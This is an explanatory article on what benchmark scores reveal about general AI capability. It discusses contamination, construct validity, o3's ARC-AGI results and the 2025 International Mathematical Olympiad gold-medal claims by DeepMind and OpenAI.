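# Benchmark breakthroughs and saturation as evidence of general AI capability

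## What links a benchmark score to general capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. One example is GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. A language model reads each problem, writes an answer, and earns a point if it exactly matches the reference answer. AI companies publish results on many such tests when they release a model. When a system suddenly does well on a benchmark that researchers had thought was hard, some people see the score as a step towards general capability, which is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including kinds nobody prepared the system for. Others attribute the score to leaked answers, narrow training or sheer computation.

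Benchmarking grew out of an attempt to get away from claims about general intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military agency that had funded AI research through years of unmet promises. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted a more modest approach, in which researchers used public data to build a solution to a concrete problem and then competed on data they had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to support claims about general capabilities again.

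Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. For some years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits for programs to identify. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers treat MNIST as solved.

### Test sets, computation and software

What a benchmark score shows about general capability depends a good deal on who has seen the questions. Anyone can read a public test set, so its contents may end up in a model's training data. The owners of a semi-private set show it only to the companies whose models they test, and the owners of a private set show it to no outside party. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles by the computer scientist François Chollet, has all three kinds of set. Each puzzle gives a few demonstrations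 of one grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), counts 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private and 100 private. The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' machines, so testing them means sending the questions there. Entrants for ARC's prize, by contrast, submit programs that run on the competition's own servers without internet access.

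Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Mitchell contrasts a handwriting-recognition network, which needs long training and then answers almost at once, with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had no training and searched through huge numbers of positions during play. Recent "reasoning" models use a lot of computation at both stages. They write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. A tester can also run the same question many times and keep the most common answer, as OpenAI did with its o3 model on ARC in December 2024.

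Finally, a score can depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task during a test, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. The set-up can matter even for school arithmetic. The creators of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends making such help part of the benchmark, because otherwise scores may vary with the testing arrangements.

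### The chain of inference

Anyone who takes a high score as evidence of general capability relies on four inferences, stated or not. For a model that does well on GSM8K, they are as follows.

1. The score reflects performance on these items: the model worked out the answers to the problems in the set.
2. The items represent a wider class of tasks: the model would do about as well on other grade-school word problems.
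3. Success on that class shows the named ability: the model can carry out multi-step mathematical reasoning.
4. The named ability is evidence of general capability: a system that reasons this well in mathematics will do well at many other kinds of task.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a similar sequence slightly differently and write its general form as M(F) ∧ A → I. A measurement M on a set of models F supports an inference I only when combined with assumptions A, and more ambitious inferences require stronger assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the argument to a bridge with several spans, an image they take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. If one span fails, the conclusion may fail even if the rest hold.

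The first inference can fail because of contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then have recalled solutions it could not have worked out, so its score is not a reliable guide even to how well it can solve those problems.

The move from these items to others like them is largely a matter of statistics. What a tester observes is the average error over the n items in the set,

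R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ a question, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the rule that scores the gap between the model's answer and the correct one. What the tester wants is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population of such questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together license the step: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. The last is not a formality. If a system could solve 75% of all ARC-like puzzles, the luck of the draw would typically shift its score on a set of 100 by about four percentage points in either direction. Mitchell considers 100 puzzles too few for strong conclusions.

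Independence can also fail without a leak, because researchers who work on the same benchmark for years keep the methods that happen to suit it. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine ImageNet most closely, a collection of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 using the original method, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues blamed small differences in how they had gathered the pictures more than adaptation to the old set, because the newer and better models dropped less. Whatever the cause, ImageNet scores predicted which of two models was stronger better than they predicted how often either would make mistakes elsewhere.

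Benchmark-fitting means training or selecting a system to do well on one kind of test, without a matching gain in the ability for which the test is named. It threatens the second inference when the system has learned patterns specific to one set of questions, and the third when the system can handle the whole class of questions through a shortcut that doesn't require the ability. The AI company DeepMind trained a network that scored very highly at the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. Mitchell recounts that when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played dramatically worse. It had apparently taken such a shortcut, learning which arrangements of pixels called for which action without forming a real concept of a paddle or a ball.

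Someone who objects that a benchmark is narrow can accept all of this and reject only the last inference, from skill at the task to general capability. Deep Blue really could play chess, and people could doubt that it could do anything else without suspecting a trick. Disputes over cost and harness are different because they concern whether the testers tested a model answering once, the same model taking the most common answer from a thousand attempts, or a model with software written to help it.

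Answering one objection may therefore leave the others unanswered. Using a private test set is a strong response to the concern that answers leaked, but it doesn't address the concern that the test is narrow. Critics who call a test narrow have usually accepted that the score was genuine.

### Construct validity, performance and competence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A related distinction is between performance, the observed test score, and competence, the underlying ability the score is taken to show.

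In a driving test, the examiner sees a performance, about half an hour of driving on certain roads in that day's weather. The licence is meant to certify competence, the ability to drive safely wherever the holder goes next. A capable driver may fail because of nerves, and a poor one may pass because the instructor rehearsed the examiner's usual route with them. A test with high construct validity would rarely produce either result.

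Test scores can also understate or overstate what a language model can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot reply in the format required by a test of whether they can follow another person's mistaken belief. A model that fails this test may still assign the higher probability to the correct ending of the story, so judging it only by the failed reply would underrate it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the opposite error. It pairs versions of the same logic problem, built from chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations, and checks whether a model treats both versions alike. Up to a chain length of 128, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored at least 94% on the original problems and were consistent across at least 87.9% of the pairs. At a length of 1,024, GPT-5 still scored 76% but was consistent on only 67%. Both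 are older models, but the result still matters for how models are tested, because accuracy alone made their grasp of the problem look steadier than it was.

One way to establish a benchmark's construct validity, again from psychology, is to check whether its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and differ from those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Another way is to treat capability as a hidden quantity and estimate it statistically from many results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities, and offers a model of this kind. Its capability estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than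 those of scaling-law models, the statistical models that computer scientists more often use for this purpose.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable for measuring competence that carries over between tasks. It holds that researchers learn more from questions designed to trip a model up and from inspecting its internal workings. It reports that these methods gave strong evidence that language models lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That evidence dates from early 2025 at the latest, so it cannot establish what later models can do, but the argument about method does not depend on the date.

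### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

The systematic review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how seriously benchmark designers take these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, the latest from 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method, and its designers' conclusions. When a second reviewer went over 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the review's percentages are approximate.

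About a fifth of the papers did not define what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were contested. Roughly six in ten benchmarks therefore had a disputed definition or none, which makes it unclear what ability success on them demonstrates.

The questions were often poorly chosen too. Designers used only readily available data in 12.3% of cases and partly relied on it in another 27%. Roughly four in ten benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which raises the chance that the material was in a model's training data. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the other 84% cannot easily tell a real difference between two models from noise. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

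*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. The review's counts don't support a conclusion that strong, because a benchmark may be valid even if its designer has published no evidence that it is. In their worked example, Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, even though they think contamination has probably helped raise scores over time. They object to readers treating those scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Because the review covered conference papers, it may also have missed benchmarks that industry laboratories release without peer review.

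### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet based ARC on a more radical criticism. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task, however high, is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce as much of it as they want with unlimited training data or hand-written knowledge. Such skill reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. One of his examples is chess. People learn it using general faculties that also serve them elsewhere, so a person's skill at chess is evidence of those faculties, whereas a program's skill may come from its programmers.

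Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far new situations differ from that experience. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience. He also distinguished degrees of generalisation, from handling new examples of a familiar task to handling wholly unfamiliar kinds of task. An ordinary benchmark with a held-back test set measures only the lowest degree.

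ARC was Chollet's attempt to measure more. Its puzzles presuppose only basic notions, such as objects, symmetry and spatial relations, and each comes with so few demonstrations that practice should help little. ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, summarises the definition in *ARC-AGI Series* as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" The organisers renamed the test ARC-AGI in 2024, after artificial general intelligence, although Chollet has said that it is not an acid test for that. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest version, keeps the definition and applies it by placing a system in an unfamiliar environment and scoring it on how many moves it needs compared with people. The count of moves doesn't include the computation used to choose each one.

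Few critics dispute that learning quickly is a sign of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts this but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a definition tied so closely to one family of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. As with other benchmarks, someone still has to show that efficiency at ARC's grid puzzles goes with efficiency at learning other things. In 2019, Chollet himself listed among the benchmark's weaknesses that "test validity is not established".

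## What did o3's ARC-AGI score show in December 2024?

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's benchmark, up from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chollet had designed the puzzles so that a system could not solve them by recalling what it already knew, and he called the result a breakthrough. How much the score shows about general capability depends on whether the puzzles did rule out recall, and on how OpenAI prepared and ran the model.

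### How an ARC task works

ARC's files store each grid as rows of whole numbers, with one number for each colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives this example, in which 0 marks an empty cell and a slash marks the start of a new row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
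| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | to be found |

A solver might start by comparing each input with its output. Every input has one coloured cell, and every output is a square filled with that cell's colour. The cell's colour and position change between demonstrations, so the simplest rule is to fill the grid with the one colour present. For the test input, this gives four 8s.

A solver could infer the wrong rule even from a puzzle this easy. In all three demonstrations the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left-hand column" fits them as well as the correct one. The left-hand column rule fails on the test input because that column is empty.

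Real ARC tasks are harder. Their grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and the rule may be to extend a diagonal line until it rebounds off an obstacle, or to find the shape that appears most often. The solver also has to work out the size of the output grid, and an answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, and ARC Prize now allows two.

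In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gave several reasons why memory should be of little use on ARC. Each task has its own rule, and no test task appears in the training set. He wrote the tasks by hand because a developer might reverse-engineer a program that generated them and solve them all at once. Keeping some tasks private stops developers from working out the answers themselves and building them into the software.

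Chollet expected that if a machine solved ARC as well as people do, users could teach it a wide range of other tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it with the hope of Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. His main worry was that, with only 1,000 tasks, many might share the same few ideas, and a program could exploit the overlap without any intelligence. He planned public competitions partly to test for such a shortcut, since he thought competitors would soon find one if it existed.

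### Scores before o3

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, was a brute-force program that searched through combinations of basic, hand-written grid operations for one that fitted the demonstrations. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it solved about 20% of the private tasks and that similar programs dominated for the next three years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that brute force without AI could solve at least half of the benchmark, but that beating ARC this way would require generating more than 100 million candidates per task.

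Language models did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 0%, and after four years of bigger models and more data, GPT-4o scored only 5%. Chollet took this as evidence that such models could reproduce what they had learned but could not adapt to anything new.

Competitors made faster progress in 2024 with test-time training, in which a program makes altered copies of a task's few demonstrations and uses them to adjust a language model before it answers. One such entry reached 53.5% on the private set, and the highest score of the year was about 55%, according to Mitchell in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*.

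OpenAI's first reasoning models had already improved on GPT-4o before o3. In September 2024, ARC Prize measured o1-preview at 18% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop that adds 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro. Knoop's figures may mix public and semi-private sets, since his 21% for o1-preview matches its score on the public tasks. Even so, they make the jump to o3 look less abrupt than a comparison with GPT-4o alone. Most of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% happened in several steps over a few months, within one family of models.

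### The December test

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test an unreleased model, which ARC Prize later called o3-preview, and to present the results at a company event. Chollet described the test in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's direction, the testers used two settings, with six and 1,024 samples, or separate attempts, per task.

On the 100 semi-private tasks, o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples and 87.5% with 1,024. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, it scored 82.8% and 91.5%. The public tasks may have been easier, since ARC Prize did not match the difficulty of its sets until ARC-AGI-2, the harder version it released in 2025. The higher public scores therefore do not necessarily mean that some answers had leaked.

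o3's score of 87.5% passed the 85% threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize. OpenAI could not claim the money because entrants had to publish their code and run it offline on the private tasks, and because o3's run had used thousands of dollars' worth of computation per task.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained this model on 75% of ARC's public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier tasks that Chollet had published for developers. ARC Prize marked the results as "tuned" and noted that it had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much training on the 300 tasks had raised the score.

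The rules allowed such training. Chollet's 2019 paper had assumed that anyone taking the test would have the whole training set, although he thought a solver shouldn't strictly need it. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, a forum post, accepts that the rules allowed the training but argues that a test permitting such preparation no longer tests for AGI. It also notes that people at OpenAI denied having "fine-tuned" o3 for ARC. The denial and the disclosure can both be true, because a company can mix ARC tasks into a model's general training without a separate round devoted to them. "Cheated" is too strong for a permitted and disclosed use of public data. The post's complaint applies more strongly to the comparison with GPT-4o, which ARC Prize had tested with a plain prompt and no optimisation for the benchmark.

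Chollet's report also said that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then score 81% on the private set. An ensemble pools many programs, so one may supply the answer where another fails. This one's score lies between o3-preview's two scores, though on a different set of tasks, and nobody took it as a step towards general intelligence. ARC Prize had warned in its own guide that ensembles were unlikely to solve tasks outside the public datasets. The ensemble's success suggests that the private tasks resembled the public ones more than they were designed to, and that a score of around 80% doesn't by itself demonstrate the ability Chollet had in mind.

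The two results are not equivalent, however. Competitors had built their entries to solve ARC, whereas OpenAI reported gains for o3 on quite different tests the same day. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 solved about 25%, up from 2% for the best previous model. The case for taking o3's ARC score as a sign of broader ability rests partly on such results outside ARC.

### Breakthrough, but not AGI

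Chollet called o3's performance "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. In his view, a model such as GPT-4o stores a huge number of small programs learned from human writing, and responds to a prompt by fetching and running the one that fits. It can therefore be very good at familiar tasks, but it fails when a task needs a program it hasn't stored. He thought that o3 differed because it could combine the pieces it had into a new program while answering, and that this explained why it succeeded where much larger versions of GPT-3 had not.

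ARC Prize's view had changed considerably since it wrote about o1 three months earlier. It had then described the new reasoning models as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and expected them to keep struggling with problems that required a new kind of reasoning. After o3, Chollet wrote that the same series of models had fixed this weakness.

Chollet also claimed that nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4 more computation. That is probably right for scores as high as o3's, but a result in ARC Prize's September article weakens the contrast between GPT-4 and o3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each task and running them to see which reproduced the demonstrations. The same model scored 5% when ARC Prize simply asked it for the answer. Many guesses and a reliable way to check them could therefore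 cover a good deal of the distance from 5% to o3's scores, even without a new kind of model.

Despite his enthusiasm, Chollet denied that o3 was AGI. Even at the higher setting, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find very easy. Early trials led him to think o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where he expected a clever person to score over 95% without training. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

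The two halves of his verdict are consistent. A person can accept the third inference in the chain set out earlier, that o3 adapted to unfamiliar puzzles, and still reject the fourth, that this ability implies general capability. The organisers caused some of the confusion. ARC Prize has described ARC-AGI-1 as an "AGI yardstick", and Mitchell observed that the benchmark's name suggests that solving it amounts to AGI.

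In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, also stressed that OpenAI had not shown AGI. He added that no outside scientists had yet examined o3, so nobody could really know how important the advance was. ARC Prize had itself tested o3 on tasks it kept unpublished, which partly answers this complaint, but it could not inspect how OpenAI had built or trained the system.

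### Mitchell's doubts about the method

Mitchell admired ARC before o3's result. Her paper *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presented it as a promising way to test both abilities. She was drawn to three assumptions she found in Chollet's work: a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself, a few demonstrations should be enough for each task, and the solver should ideally use little computation.

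Mitchell thought the leading competition entries of 2024 had broken all three assumptions. Their developers had generated extra training tasks to prepare a language model for ARC, extra demonstrations to adjust it to each puzzle, and large numbers of candidate answers. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC tasks, but Mitchell saw no sign that the company had generated extra tasks or demonstrations, though she said she was not certain. o3's 1,024 samples clearly broke the third assumption. She at first called this brute force, but withdrew the term because a trained model proposes plausible lines of reasoning rather than trying every possibility.

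The third assumption has the least support in Chollet's original 2019 definition. That definition counted only prior knowledge and experience against a system, and he mentioned computational efficiency only as something others might add. By that definition, the 300 training tasks matter more than the 1,024 samples because they count as experience.

Mitchell was most curious about whether o3 had solved the puzzles with the kind of abstraction that ARC was meant to test. A person who understands that an object keeps its shape when it changes colour can use the idea in a new puzzle or outside puzzles. A correct grid doesn't show whether o3 could do the same. She proposed testing such systems on variations of the same tasks and on the same concepts in other settings, which she and her colleagues had begun to do with a benchmark called ConceptARC. This doesn't contradict Chollet's report of the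 scores. He had inferred from o3's success on new puzzles that it could adapt to novelty, and Mitchell wanted evidence that it could also do so outside ARC's format.

### Two guesses about how o3 worked

OpenAI published little about how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched for a solution much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches for a move. In his account, o3 explored many possible chains of thought (a reasoning model's written steps), each serving as a kind of program in ordinary language, and a second model evaluated which ones were worth pursuing. Chollet saw a weakness in this because the second model's evaluation of a program written in English may be wrong, whereas a computer can run real code and check the result against the demonstrations, as Greenblatt had done.

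Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed. He argued in his *Interconnects* article that o3 was a single language model producing its ordinary output. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts, and then took a majority vote over many answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, doubted at the time whether a system like o3 still counted as one.

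Lambert's main argument started from the cost of each task, which appeared to be roughly $5,000. At the price of o1's output, that would pay for about 80 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. No model could produce that many in one response, so people had begun to imagine an elaborate search. But 80 million tokens split between 1,024 separate answers is about 78,000 each, a plausible length for a reasoning model.

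ARC Prize's published token counts give this some support. On the semi-private tasks, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with six samples per task and 5.7 billion with 1,024, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. With the larger budget, o3 seems to have made more attempts of the same length. The pattern is less clear on the public tasks, where o3 used about 46,000 tokens per sample in one setting and 23,000 in the other. A search within each sample could also have produced any of these totals. Lambert's explanation is simpler, and he said that OpenAI employees had supported it, but the published figures don't rule out Chollet's.

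If o3 contained a new search mechanism, Chollet could accept its score and still think that language models alone were incapable of adapting to novelty. If Lambert was right, a language model had adapted to novelty after a different kind of training, and the earlier failures were weaker evidence of such models' limits than Chollet had supposed.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model under the name o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. These settings control how long the model reasons, while the two December settings differed in the number of samples, so "low" does not mean the same thing in both tests. At medium effort, the model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if it had solved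 all seven, it would have scored only 60%.

At high effort the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The tasks it finished first tended to be the easier ones, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the December scores, though it looks close to them. ARC Prize left it off the leaderboard and warned readers against treating it as representative.

In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus was suspicious of the demo and grouped it with other attempts by AI companies to make their results look better than they were. But the later test was not a failed replication, because OpenAI had confirmed to ARC Prize that it used a different model. The more exact complaint is that outsiders could not repeat the December test because OpenAI had not released the model used.

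ARC Prize listed five differences between the o3 tested in December 2024 and the released o3. The first was that OpenAI had used a different model, with no detail on how it differed or whether it was smaller. The second was that the released o3 could take in images as well as text. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the score on puzzles given to the model as numbers. OpenAI had also adjusted the released model for chat and other products, which may have made it somewhat worse at abstract puzzles.

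Critics had already raised the other two differences. OpenAI said that the released model had less test-time compute than o3-preview. It also said that it had not trained the new model directly on ARC, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public tasks are widely available online. ARC Prize now wrote that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be more tasks than 75% of the public training set. The narrower wording is probably correct, because it dates from the time of the test and matches Mitchell's figure of 300 tasks.

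Because all five things changed together, the comparison cannot show what caused the drop. Isolating the effect of the ARC tasks would require training o3-preview without them and testing it again under the same conditions. The December test did isolate the effect of computation by giving o3-preview different budgets, and increasing the number of samples from six to 1,024 added about 12 points. It would therefore be somewhat surprising if a smaller budget alone explained the 23-point drop from 75.7% to 53%. But ARC Prize gave no score for o3-preview with a single sample or with shorter reasoning, and performance may fall steeply at such small budgets.

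In April 2025, a version of o3 that OpenAI was prepared to sell, and that had not been directly trained on ARC, solved 53% of the semi-private tasks, about ten times as many as GPT-4o had. This makes it hard to attribute the whole rise since GPT-4o to 300 training puzzles or to a thousand attempts at each question. But because the April version was a different model from the one tested in December, its score can't be used to work out exactly how much of the December result came from reasoning and how much from preparation.

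## What did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results show?

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The problems were new and required written proofs, which made it much harder to earn marks by recall or guesswork. The announcements did not establish how the companies had run their systems or whether skill at contest problems would carry over to mathematical research.

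### The contest and its marking

Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours on separate days, with three problems in each, and may use only pen and paper. Markers award each solution between 0 and 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants win a medal, and the organisers set the medal cut-offs from each year's scores.

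The official table, IMO's *Results*, lists 72 gold medallists among the 630 human contestants in 2025, or 11.4%, well above the usual share of about 8%. The cut-offs were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. About 45 contestants scored exactly 35, so a gold cut-off one point higher would have left fewer than 30 gold medallists. Some published counts differ from the official one. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) gives 67, and *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) gives 72 in one place and 67 in another.

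Huang and Yang (2025) point out in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that the committee choosing the Olympiad problems rejects any that are too close to a known one. They contrast this with the AIME, an American qualifying contest that requires only numerical answers. Eight of the 30 AIME problems in 2025 closely resembled problems already online.

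Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad gives an idea of what a proof involves. In this problem, a line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For any whole number n ≥ 3, take all the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. Contestants had to find every value of k for which n different lines can cover all these points with exactly k of the lines sunny.

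When n is 3, there are six points: (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1). The lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover them with no sunny line. The lines x = 1, y = 1 and y = x do it with one, and y = x, x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5 do it with three. A solver could find these with a little experimenting and guess the answer "0, 1 or 3", but almost all of the proof would remain. The solver must also show that two sunny lines are impossible. A sunny line passes through at most two of the six points, so two sunny lines cover at most four, and the third line must cover at least two. Suppose the third line is x = 1, which covers three. One of the sunny lines must then pass through two of the remaining points, (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1). But every pair of these lies on x = 2, y = 1 or x + y = 4, and none of those lines is sunny. The solver has to rule out every other choice of the third line in the same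 way, and then extend the result to every n.

### From silver to gold

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems together came within a point of gold the year before. People first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had trained on millions of problems before the contest, and during the contest it continued training on variations of the contest problems until it found full solutions. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

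In 2025 DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model with Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. OpenAI used an unnamed experimental language model.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold cut-off that year | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Full marks on | 4 problems | problems 1 to 5 | problems 1 to 5 |
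| Form of the questions | Translated by hand | Official wording | Official wording |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Contest time limit | Contest time limit |
| Markers | Two prominent mathematicians | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists engaged by OpenAI |

A language model now read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a specialised solver for each branch of mathematics. This matters more for the question of general capability than the seven extra points, which are perhaps the least important change because the problems differ each year. However, proofs in English depend on human checkers, who can miss gaps that Lean would detect.

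Both 2025 systems scored zero on problem 6, as did 569 of the 630 contestants. Only six contestants solved it completely. The research organisation Epoch AI (2025) concluded that the contest revealed little new. The other five problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and Deep Think had already solved a "medium-hard" problem from the USA's national olympiad in May. The systems' failure on the "brutal" sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

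The jump from publicly available models was large, though. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had tried several of them on the same six problems. Davis and Marcus report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 13 points, six short of a bronze medal, and that none of the others averaged more than 7.

### What the markers could confirm

DeepMind took part officially. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Olympiad coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise.

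OpenAI organised its own marking. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the score. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Wei's colleague Noam Brown on why the company had not entered. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, but OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and nobody offered it any other way to take part.

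OpenAI chose the markers for its own model, which leaves more room for doubt, but it also published the proofs. Davis and Marcus, who were sceptical about much else, accepted all five as correct, though they thought three were worse than DeepMind's. For the geometry problem, Deep Think gave the kind of argument a contestant would give, while OpenAI's model turned the whole figure into equations and wrote more than 300 lines of algebra. The OpenAI model's prose was also scrappy and full of reassuring asides. Davis and Marcus took this odd style as a sign that it was not simply a standard language model, and therefore questioned whether it would be as widely useful as one.

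The official marking checked the solutions but did not verify how they were produced. Davis and Marcus wrote that the IMO had supervised DeepMind's run, but DeepMind's announcement says that the review did not extend to validating its "system, processes, or underlying model". Dolinar said that, for AI entries in general, the IMO could not check how much computation the companies had used, whether a person had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. He could still praise the solutions because a marker can tell that a proof is correct without knowing how somebody produced it.

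Of the things Dolinar listed, human help would most weaken the results as evidence. If a person had supplied the decisive idea, the proof would still be correct but would no longer show what the model could do. Both companies said their systems had worked from the official problem statements without tools or internet access, but outsiders have only the companies' word for this.

### Tao's altered contests

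The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, argued against comparing these scores with those of the students. He pointed out that students who could not be sure of bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold if some of the rules were changed. For example, the team leader might give them days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow computer algebra and textbooks. The leader might also let all six students work on a problem together, steer them towards promising approaches, or have each write a solution and submit only the best. If nobody solved anything, the leader might quietly withdraw the team.

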